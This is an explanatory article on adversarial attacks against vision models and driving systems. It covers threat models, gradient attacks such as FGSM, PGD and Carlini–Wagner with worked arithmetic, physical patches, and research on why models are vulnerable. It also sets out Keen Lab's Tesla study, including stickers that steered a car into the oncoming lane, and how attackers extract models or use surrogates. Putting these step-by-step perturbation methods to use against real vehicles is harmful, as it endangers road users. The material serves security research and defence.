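# Adversarial attacks on vision and driving systems: how known model features are exploited, and how systems are defended

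## What the attacks are and how a driving system sees

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to what a camera records, designed to make the software behind the camera give a wrong answer. Such a change to a model's input is called an adversarial perturbation. In the best-known case, the perturbation was a set of black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed the pattern beforehand, then drove toward the sign with a camera running. A person still reads the word STOP and takes the stickers for graffiti, but the image-recognition model under test labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled video frames.

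An attacker doesn't need access to a car's computer to do this, since anyone can reach signs, road surfaces and parked objects. However, the experiment did not involve a self-driving car. Eykholt and colleagues built the model themselves, knew everything about it, and cropped each frame to the sign before giving it to the model. In a driving system, there are several steps between a wrong label and a wrong manoeuvre, and much of the research examines whether an attack still works after them.

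### A vision model as a function

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A vision model is a function that turns those numbers into an answer. It is usually written f_θ(x), where x is the image and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output for a given image. Training sets these numbers, rather than an engineer writing them by hand. In supervised training, a common form, an algorithm receives examples with correct labels and adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, according to NIST (2025), the United States standards institute.

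A loss function, J(f_θ(x), y), measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score the model gives the correct label. For a picture of a stop sign, a score of 0.9 for "stop" gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training repeats this over many images and adjusts the parameters each time to reduce the loss. The model comes to rely on features, which are patterns in the input that it uses as evidence for an output. A red octagon might be one, but the loss doesn't require the features to be those a person would use.

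In the same notation, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x with true label y so that f_θ(x + δ) ≠ y. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label y*, so that f_θ(x + δ) = y*. The attacker changes the image while keeping the parameters θ fixed, which is the reverse of training.

The model in the stop-sign experiment was a classifier, which labels an image as a whole. It gives each possible label a confidence score and outputs the label with the highest score. That label can be wrong even when its score is far above the others. With the camera straight in front of the stickered stop sign, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.64 and the next label 0.11. Scores also vary with the view. At the same distance but a sharp angle, "Speed Limit 45" was still the top label, but its score was only 0.37, close to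 the 0.31 for "Stop".

Driving software usually needs a detector, which finds where objects are as well as what they are, because camera images of the road aren't already cropped to individual objects. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), write a detector's output as a set of triples: a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. Later stages of the software typically discard any box whose score falls below a threshold. An attacker can therefore make the detector miss an object by pushing the score below the threshold for every box that would otherwise have covered it. The detector doesn't have to output a different object instead.

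### From the camera to the brakes

Khan and colleagues divide a driving system into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Planning locates the vehicle, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Control converts that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide perception further. Sensors capture images and distances; a processing stage filters, synchronises and aligns them; models then detect, classify and track objects. The perception stage outputs a list of objects with positions, velocities and labels, so the planner may never receive the images.

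In *How Does openpilot Work?*, comma.ai describes the 2021 version of openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance system. The software first warps the camera image to correct for how the device is mounted on the windscreen, then passes it to a large neural network. The network outputs a desired driving path, along with lane lines, road edges and any cars ahead. A planner uses the path to compute how sharply the car should turn over the next few seconds. To plan the speed, it uses an estimate of the car ahead based on both the network and the radar. A control loop converts the plan into commands for the particular make of car 100 times a second.

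The system's output moves the car, the camera records a slightly different view, and the process runs again. This feedback can work for or against an attacker, because a small steering error changes the next image, and the system's response to that image may increase the error or correct it. A test that includes this feedback is called a closed-loop test.

Driving systems differ in how far they are split into separate modules. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *SoK* that industry mostly used separate modules, which are easier to debug and to combine with hard-coded safety rules, and that end-to-end models, which go from sensor data to driving decisions in one network, were used only for demonstration. This was already slightly oversimplified, because openpilot's network was producing a path directly, and it is a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

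A perception error can become a driving error because each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an object that perception misses is also missing from the planner's input. But many perception errors never affect the driving. Shen and colleagues point out that a missed object may be too far away to require emergency braking yet, and that object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, can tolerate a gap. A car may also take a vote over several frames before it acts on a sign. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or radar, which uses radio waves, may contradict the camera, since stickers that change how a sign looks don't change its shape.

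These corrections have limits. Tracking carries information forward, including false information. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, describe an attack called Tracker Hijacking, in which perturbing only a few frames causes a long-lasting tracking failure. The value of a second sensor depends on where the system combines the two, a step known as fusion. Gupta and Passerone explain that late fusion keeps each sensor's own decision, so the system can compare them. Early fusion merges the data before that comparison, so a perturbation in one stream can spread into the shared representation. Some cars also have few kinds of sensor to compare. Gupta and Passerone's table of sensor suites lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for recent Tesla hardware, and 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi.

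### Who is driving

In many cars, the driver is the last person who can correct the system's errors. The engineering body SAE defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none, though the car may give warnings) to 5. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over immediately. Shen and colleagues list Tesla Autopilot, Cadillac Super Cruise and openpilot as level 2. At level 3 the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over. Level 4, the level at which robotaxis operate, needs no driver in limited places and conditions, and level 5 would need no driver anywhere.

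The same attack can therefore have different consequences in different vehicles. If a level 2 car fails to detect a stop sign, an attentive driver can still brake. To check that the driver is paying attention, openpilot runs a second neural network on a driver-facing camera, which estimates head pose and whether the eyes are open. The driver also needs time to react, and has more of it when the car misses a sign far ahead than when it suddenly swerves. A driverless car has no driver on board, so any correction has to come from its other sensors and its software. It tends to have more of both, so a result on a camera-only assistance system is weak evidence about a robotaxi, and vice versa.

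### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

Before testing anything, security researchers state a threat model, meaning their assumptions about the attacker and about what counts as a successful attack. Much of the apparent disagreement between papers on driving systems comes from differences in their threat models.

Attacks differ first in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full architecture and parameters, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and works from the target's outputs or computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and hopes it transfers to the target. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds against a model it was not computed on. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without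 the parameters.

Two papers can give the same method different labels. Shen and colleagues call an attack grey-box if it uses the model's confidence scores but not its parameters, but under NIST's definition a black-box attacker may have query access, including access to those scores.

Shen and colleagues found that 66.7% of the attacks in their survey were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box. An obvious objection is that vandals don't have access to the parameters of a carmaker's model. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an attacker might reconstruct a close approximation by reverse engineering, and that anyone designing a defence should know what the strongest opponent can do. The second reply is better, but it justifies using white-box attacks to test defences and doesn't show that they are likely on the road.

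Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. A digital attack alters pixel values directly. It can change the whole image, including the background, by amounts too small for a person to notice. On the road, the attacker would have to intercept the camera data before it reaches the driving software. Li and colleagues describe a scheme that does this before the operating system processes the data. An attacker with that much access might have simpler ways to do harm.

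A physical attack changes the scene instead. The attacker controls the surface of a sign but not the trees behind it, can use only colours that a printer can reproduce, and must make the change large enough for a camera to pick up. Many physical attacks use a patch, a perturbation that can change anything within one region but nothing outside it. Others alter an object's shape or position. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed for an attack as low for cameras, giving a printed patch as their example, and medium for lidar, where the attacker needs a calibrated laser.

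What the attacker wants usually falls under one of four goals:

- **Misclassify:** the system finds the object but gives it the wrong label, either any wrong label or a chosen one.
- **Hide:** the system fails to detect an object that is there. This is a hiding attack.
- **Make appear:** the system detects an object that is not there. This is an appearing attack.
- **Misplace:** the system detects the object in the wrong position. Khan and colleagues call the version against object trackers "move-in, move-out", because it shifts the tracker's box away from the true location, and they put attacks that displace lane lines in the same group.

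Hiding a pedestrian is obviously dangerous, but an appearing attack can cause harm without a collision. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that fake a static obstacle or a permanent red light, leaving a driverless car stuck and blocking traffic.

An attack's success can be measured per frame or at the system level. The per-frame success rate is the share of single camera images in which the attack fools the model. The system-level success rate is the share of encounters in which the attack changes what the whole system shows or does. Suppose a classifier mislabels a stop sign in 85% of frames as a car approaches. The car may already have begun to brake if the correct 15% come early, but it may be too late if they come in the last few metres. The per-frame success rate is 85% in both cases. Only 25.4% of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed included any system-level evaluation.

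Adversarial perturbations differ from two related kinds of attack, data poisoning and sensor jamming or spoofing. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the resulting model is faulty. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. An adversarial perturbation leaves the model unchanged and alters only its input after training, which NIST calls evasion. Jamming and spoofing target the sensor's signal. For example, a laser can add false points to a lidar scan, a radio transmitter can create a phantom car on radar, and a fake satellite signal can move the vehicle on its own map. These categories can overlap. Shen and colleagues classify a translucent film with coloured spots, stuck to the camera lens, as a sensor attack, although it affects the image much as a patch does.

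### From digital images to the road

The first attacks on learned models were digital. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues published work on evading machine-learning models at test time. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the fast gradient method, which uses a first-order approximation of the loss to construct a perturbation. In both cases the attacker fed the altered input directly to the model. It was not yet known whether a perturbation would still work after being printed and viewed through a camera. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, viewed them through a smartphone camera and found that a classifier could still get them wrong. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames while pose, distance and light stayed fairly stable.

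Roads are not stable in that way. In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues found that detectors held up against altered road signs, and titled their paper *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*. The stop-sign stickers that followed that year did not refute this result, since they attacked classifiers rather than detectors. In 2018, however, two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera-based object detection.

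After that the field grew quickly. Shen and colleagues found 53 papers on attacks and defences specific to driving systems, 85% of them published after 2019, and the targets had expanded from signs to include lane detection, object tracking and lidar. Attacks on systems that combine sensors have been studied less. Khan and colleagues found only seven among the 48 studies they examined, and some of those seven attacked the combined system by manipulating a single sensor.

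## How known parameters yield a perturbation

To reduce a model's loss, a training algorithm computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An attacker who has a copy of the model can run nearly the same calculation for each pixel value in the image. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(f_θ(x), y), which has one entry for each pixel value. If an entry is 0.5, raising that value slightly raises the loss by about half as much. If an entry is negative, the attacker raises the loss by lowering the value.

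Computing this gradient requires the model's parameters. A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer typically multiplies its inputs by weights (which make up most of the parameters), adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. A pixel affects the loss through all of these layers. The chain rule of calculus gives its total effect by multiplying the effects at each layer, which depend on that layer's weights. Backpropagation does this for all the pixels together, working from the loss back to the image, and takes about as much computation as running the model a few times.

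Someone without the parameters could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and observing how the output scores change. For an image with 30,000 pixel values, each gradient takes about 30,000 queries, and some attacks use a hundred gradients or more.

### A linear example

The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score s = w·x + b. It converts the score into a probability for one of two labels with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the image is 100 by 100 pixels in three colours, which makes 30,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the image gets a score of 2, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.88.

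The attacker may change each input by at most 2/255, or two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. For this model, each entry of the gradient is −(1 − 0.88) times the weight, so its size is about 0.0012 and its sign is opposite to the weight's. The attacker therefore lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008, but all 30,000 changes together lower it by 2.35. The score falls from 2 to −0.35 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.41, so the model now gives the wrong answer.

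If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is about 0.014, and the probability stays at 0.88. The aligned perturbation is no larger at any pixel, but it causes a shift about 173 times as large (the square root of 30,000). A model that is robust to random noise may therefore have no protection against an attacker who knows the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a limit of ε on each change, the score can move by ε·m·n. The possible shift in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. They tested a linear model on handwritten 3s and 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε set to 0.25. This limit is a quarter of the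 full pixel range and far more than 2/255, but a person can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

### One step, many steps and the smallest change

The recipe from the linear example also works on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(f_θ(x), y))

The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss for the correct label, and backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker then multiplies the sign of each gradient entry by ε, the largest change allowed per pixel, and adds the result to the image. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the result instead. Using only the sign changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, which is the best choice if the loss is linear in the input.

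For the linear classifier, this perturbation is the most damaging one within the limit. For a deep network it is an estimate, because the attacker measures the slope at the original image and assumes it stays the same up to the altered one. The estimate is often good enough to fool the network. In the same paper, a perturbation with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed a large image classifier's label for a photograph. At ε = 0.25, a smaller network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

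Projected gradient descent replaces the single guess with many short steps, and measures the slope again at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in this form:

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ J(f_θ(x_k), y)) )

Here α is the step size, usually a fraction of ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The method is called descent because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the loss. The attacker often starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the run from several such points, in case one run gets stuck at a poor local maximum.

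Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a deep network's loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in clearly different places, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used small images, and they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture is still why researchers so often use projected gradient descent to test defences and to generate examples for adversarial training.

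Both methods fix the size of the change and look for the greatest damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reversed this and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Their attack finds the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The Z values in the second term are logits, the raw scores for each label before the model converts them into probabilities. If "stop" has a logit of 5 and the target label has 3, with every other label lower, g is 2. It falls to 0 when the two labels tie. If κ = 0, g stops falling there, but if κ = 4, it keeps falling until the target leads by 4. The higher κ requires a larger perturbation but makes the model more confident in the wrong label.

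The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to the label relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the best solution barely changes the image. The attacker finds a suitable value by binary search, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attack methods.

To make the search easier, Carlini and Wagner wrote the altered image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, because this formula keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 for any w. They also used logits rather than probabilities, which flatten out when a model is very confident and leave almost no gradient to follow. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting altered images, credits the logits for the attack's success against defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a model on another model's output probabilities.

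In the linear example, the smallest change that gives the two labels equal scores is 1.7/255 per input. The fast gradient sign method would still change each input by the full 2/255.

### From every pixel to a patch

These limits suit a digital attack. For a patch, the attacker replaces the small limit on every pixel with a mask, inside which any change is allowed. In notation close to that of *Jujutsu* (2021), a paper on defending against such attacks, a mask m has the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. With p for the contents of the patch and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the altered image is

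x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

In a patch attack, the attacker still needs the gradient, but multiplies it by a mask so that only pixels in the patch change. These pixels only have to be valid colours, so the attacker no longer projects them onto a small range around the original image.

In the linear example, if the inputs under the patch start at mid-grey, each can move by 0.5 in either direction, which is 64 times as far as 2/255. Changing about 470 inputs, or 1.6% of the image, is then enough to shift the score by 2.35. A deep network won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but there too a few large changes can replace many small ones.

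In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a single patch to work on many images, in any position. They maximised the average score of the target label over random images, positions and transformations of the patch. The transformations help the patch survive printing and changes of viewpoint. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a banana as a toaster when the patch was placed beside it. They described the patch as extremely salient to the network, so the classifier responds to it more strongly than to the real object.

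Brown and colleagues' method needed the classifier's internals, as *PatchCleanser* (2021), another defence paper, points out. But they noted that an attacker could post a finished patch online for others to print, so only the person who computes the patch needs the parameters.

### Why models respond to such small changes

None of these methods explains why a model that labels ordinary images correctly responds so strongly to changes a person can't see. An attacker with the parameters doesn't need to know, because the gradient works whatever the reason. The reason matters more to someone building a defence, who has to decide whether to change the data, the training or the network.

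Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to linearity. Engineers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so small aligned changes add up as they do in the linear example. As this explanation implies, simple linear models are vulnerable too, and random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Training a network on images with random noise left it with an error rate of 86.2% against the fast gradient sign method, while training it on images produced by the attack reduced the rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

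The account also suggests that less linear models should be harder to fool, but the evidence for this is weaker. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reply that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. The straight line from an image to its fast-gradient version crossed many of these regions, and tended to cross them more densely than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but that is too strong, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. Stronger evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues, who found that effective perturbations matched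 the original gradient less and less as the allowed change grew.

A larger gap in the linearity account is that it doesn't explain why training gave the model those particular weights, only how the model adds up many small changes.

#### Useful features that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues answer that the weights reflect real patterns in the data. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with labels y of +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

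E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a model for using such features, since they help it label ordinary images.

We can extend the linear example to include such a feature. Suppose that in images of one class, each input is shifted by an average of 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, and in the other class by the same amount in the opposite direction. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 25/255 hides this shift in any single pixel. Yet the weighted sum averages +1.18 for one class and −1.18 for the other, with a spread of only about 0.17, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. After scaling,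 it is about 0.99-useful. A change of 2/255 per input moves the average from +1.18 to −1.18, so under attack the scaled sum's average agreement with the label is −0.99.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained models on images that look mislabelled to a person. They took a training image, such as a photo of a dog, and chose a different label, such as "cat". They used projected gradient descent to add a small perturbation that made a standard classifier label the image "cat", then stored it with that label. They trained a new model on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

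With randomly chosen new labels, the new model scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. It scored 87.9% on a set of larger photographs grouped into nine classes. These results suggest that the perturbations were not meaningless quirks of the first classifier, because the new model should have learned nothing useful from such quirks.

In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs, for example, became "horse". A model that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs horses and score close to zero. The new model still scored 43.7% and 64.4% on the two sets. This is stronger evidence than the random-label version, because traces of the visible features can only lower the score here, whereas they can raise it slightly when the labels are random. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026),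 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a model with some resistance to attack. This result has held up less well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the model's resistance was limited against stronger attacks. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a model was only 2.0% accurate when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. Removing non-robust features from the data is evidently harder than the original result suggested.

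Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features are really features. They trained models on them using other tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise, and then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the models had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 0.307 of the accuracy of ordinary images, while robust features gave 0.791. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They may be right, but a classifier trained on labelled images still uses these shortcuts.

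#### Perturbations that carry no feature

The relabelling experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful features, but it doesn't show that all do. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one model but don't change the answers of other models trained the same way from different random starting points. He called such examples "just bugs". Crawford and colleagues repeated his construction and trained new models on the relabelled results. The new models' accuracy on ordinary images was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such perturbations exist.

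The size limit on an ordinary attack affects how often its perturbations fool one model but barely affect other copies of it. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each perturbation changed the average output of four other copies, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as replacing the image with a real one of the target class. They counted results near 0 as bugs. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. An attacker who is allowed larger changes therefore mostly ends up using features that other models share.

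Perturbations built to affect only one model are also more fragile than ordinary ones. With a limit of 16/255, Crawford and colleagues applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the altered images. Ordinary perturbations still produced the wrong label 95.1% of the time, but the model went back to the correct label for 85.7% of the perturbations built to affect it alone. A camera on a moving car also shifts and recolours what it records, so these single-model perturbations are probably less useful to an attacker on the road, though the experiment did not include printed or photographed images.

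Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, provides further evidence of two separate weaknesses. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average change per pixel needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051.

#### Many features in the same units

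A more recent account attributes adversarial examples to interference between features inside the network. Networks seem to represent more features in a layer than the layer has units, by giving each feature a direction across many units and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. For example, two units can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart, but raising one feature then lowers the reading of the other two. On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their interference adds up on the feature that decides the label. That would explain why perturbations look like noise.

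The superposition account of adversarial vulnerability predicts that vulnerability rises with the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis found this pattern in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in these networks. In a standard image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Projected gradient descent attacks raised the number of active features in the last block of layers from about 126 to 351 per image, but they could not change superposition there to test its effect on robustness.

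Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation for a small linear network from the overlaps between its features. Real attacks matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This is unsurprising, because in a linear network the derived direction is the gradient of the difference between two labels' scores, which any gradient attack will roughly follow.

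The control experiment is better evidence. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its features apart, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The way features overlapped also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When patterns in the data forced networks to arrange their features the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, but only 5% did when the networks were trained on unrelated features and arranged them differently.

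Superposition explains attacks on ordinary networks less well. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output and checked whether overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. With two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and leave open whether it is necessary.

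#### What the experiments settle

The relabelling experiments show that adversarial perturbations can be more than quirks of a single model, and Nakkiran's construction shows that they need not carry useful features. Linearity is compatible with both results because it describes how small changes add up, whatever the weights represent. These findings come from toy networks and image classifiers under small changes to whole images, so it is uncertain how far they apply to patches or detectors.

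Superposition and non-robust features are harder to separate as explanations. Gorton and Lewis accept the relabelling result and explain it by saying that a perturbation contains interfering combinations of features the network uses. If superposition is the main cause, giving a network enough room to keep its features apart should remove most of the vulnerability, even with the same training data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the fragile patterns would still be in the data, and a model trained only for accuracy would still use them. Testing this on an ordinary image classifier would require a way to control superposition directly, which Gorton and Lewis did not have.

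## How attackers obtain or approximate a model

Computing an exact gradient requires the model's parameters, which most carmakers keep secret. An attacker may still obtain them, or may work with less information. Access ranges from having the whole model, if the developer has published it, to only being able to send queries, which are inputs chosen to observe the model's outputs.

### Published driving software

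Because openpilot is open source, anyone can download it, run its network on an ordinary computer and compute gradients. Sato, Shen and colleagues assumed full white-box knowledge in *Demo* (2021), where a computed road patch made openpilot hit obstacles in a simulator. Attackers also get the surrounding code, including the planner and the control loop, so they can test a whole encounter before going near a road.

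### Reverse engineering a production car

Even if a carmaker doesn't publish its model, every car it sells contains a copy that an attacker can study. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent Keen Security Lab, is the most detailed public account of such a study. It covers a Tesla Model S running Autopilot software from 2018.

The team used software vulnerabilities, which Tesla has since fixed, to gain full control of the Autopilot computer. They could then read its programs, watch them run, replace a camera image just before it entered a network, and record the output. They needed this access only to develop the wiper and lane attacks. The finished attacks work through the camera, so they can work on a car that nobody has hacked.

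Tesla used a single large network with many outputs for most tasks, including lane detection. A separate, smaller network detected rain. It took images from a wide-angle camera behind the windscreen and estimated how likely the glass was to be wet, as a number between 0 and 1. Other code took the lane output, located the lines, filtered out false ones and added the rest to a virtual map, which the controller used for steering. Most of the controller's code was unrelated to vision.

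Although the team had the networks, they could not compute gradients. Tesla had converted the rain network's arithmetic from 32-bit decimals to 8-bit integers to make it faster, and some layers were proprietary compiled code. The team therefore treated it as a black box. Sending each test image to the car and getting the result back took at least a second. The team tried estimating the gradient and training a substitute network, but both were too slow. A raw camera frame has about 1.2 million values, so estimating one full gradient with two queries per value would have taken 28 days.

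The team turned to particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradient. The search starts with 50 random noise patterns, adds each to the image and records the rain score. Each pattern then moves toward a mix of its own best version so far and the best version found by any pattern, and the cycle repeats. One run raised a dry image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, well above the roughly 0.25 that the team counted as a success. A person could hardly see the difference. When the team fed the altered image to the car, the wipers started running very fast.

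This was still a digital attack. The team then confined the noise to a patch, which lowered the score but kept it above the threshold. But they couldn't reproduce the patch's shape and brightness in front of a real camera. They solved this by putting a screen in front of the car and running the search on what the camera recorded. Scattered black and white dots barely changed the score, probably because the camera couldn't resolve them. A texture resembling stone or water had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

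Lane lines were harder to hide. Strong digital noise made a line disappear from the network's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches on a real road also removed a line from the car's display, though the team thought any driver would notice the patches. The team concluded that lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

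They then tested whether the network, which was good at recognising lanes, would also detect one that wasn't there. Adding a few small marks to a camera image made the network detect a lane with high confidence. On a real road, small stickers at an intersection led the car, with Autosteer on, into the oncoming lane. The team found that the steering decision depended only on the camera's lane recognition, and argued that the car should have rejected a lane leading into oncoming traffic.

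Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with a summary of the study. Tesla said of the wipers that a television directly in front of the windscreen "is not a real-world situation that drivers would face", and that the automatic setting was still in beta. It said of the lanes that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. The team had also steered the car with a gamepad through ordinary hacking of the Autopilot computer, without adversarial perturbations. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind this before receiving the report. The Register (2019) reported that Elon Musk called the research "solid work".

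Tesla's reply on the wipers is reasonable. The researchers suggested that an attacker could use a roadside display or a screen on the back of a taxi, but they tested neither. The reply on the lanes is weaker because Tesla doesn't dispute what the car did and relies entirely on the driver, a defense that wouldn't apply to a driverless car. The researchers reported no success rate over repeated trials for either attack, so the study shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

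### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can query a model may be able to build a copy of it, a process called model extraction. This is easy for the linear model described earlier, with 30,000 inputs and a score of w·x + b. A black image, with every input at 0, gives a score of b. An image with one input at 1 and the rest at 0 gives b plus that input's weight. The attacker can recover the whole model with 30,001 queries, then compute every later gradient without querying the target again.

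Attackers usually approximate a deep network rather than recover it exactly. They collect images, record the target's outputs, and train their own network to reproduce them. The copy may match the target on ordinary images and still have different gradients. Attackers can improve the copy by generating new images in the directions where its output changes fastest, querying the target on those images, and training again.

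An attacker needs to extract a model only once, whereas estimating gradients requires new queries at every step. Keen Lab rejected extraction because of the one-second delay per query, but at that rate collecting 100,000 training examples would take about 28 hours. A more patient attacker might have accepted that, although nobody knows whether 100,000 examples would have been enough.

### Surrogates trained on public data

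An attacker without any access to the target can train or download a surrogate for the same task, compute a perturbation on it and rely on that perturbation also fooling the target, which is called transfer. *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao's master's thesis on attacks against sign recognition, traces the discovery of transfer to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They found that perturbations carried over between networks with different training data and settings. Researchers later found transfer even between neural networks and quite different kinds of classifier.

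The linear model shows how similar the surrogate has to be. Suppose its weights are the same size as the target's, but only a share p of them have the same sign. Each matching weight moves the target's score in the direction the attacker wants, and each mismatch moves it back by the same amount. The total shift is therefore

ε · m · n · (2p − 1)

where ε is the limit on each change, m the size of each weight and n the number of inputs. The attacker has to move the score by 2. If each input can change by 2/255, about 93% of the signs must match. At 4/255, 72% is enough. At 16/255, a common limit in transfer experiments, it takes only 56%, and two unrelated models would match on about 50%. A rough surrogate can therefore be good enough if the attacker is free to make larger changes, as they usually are on the road.

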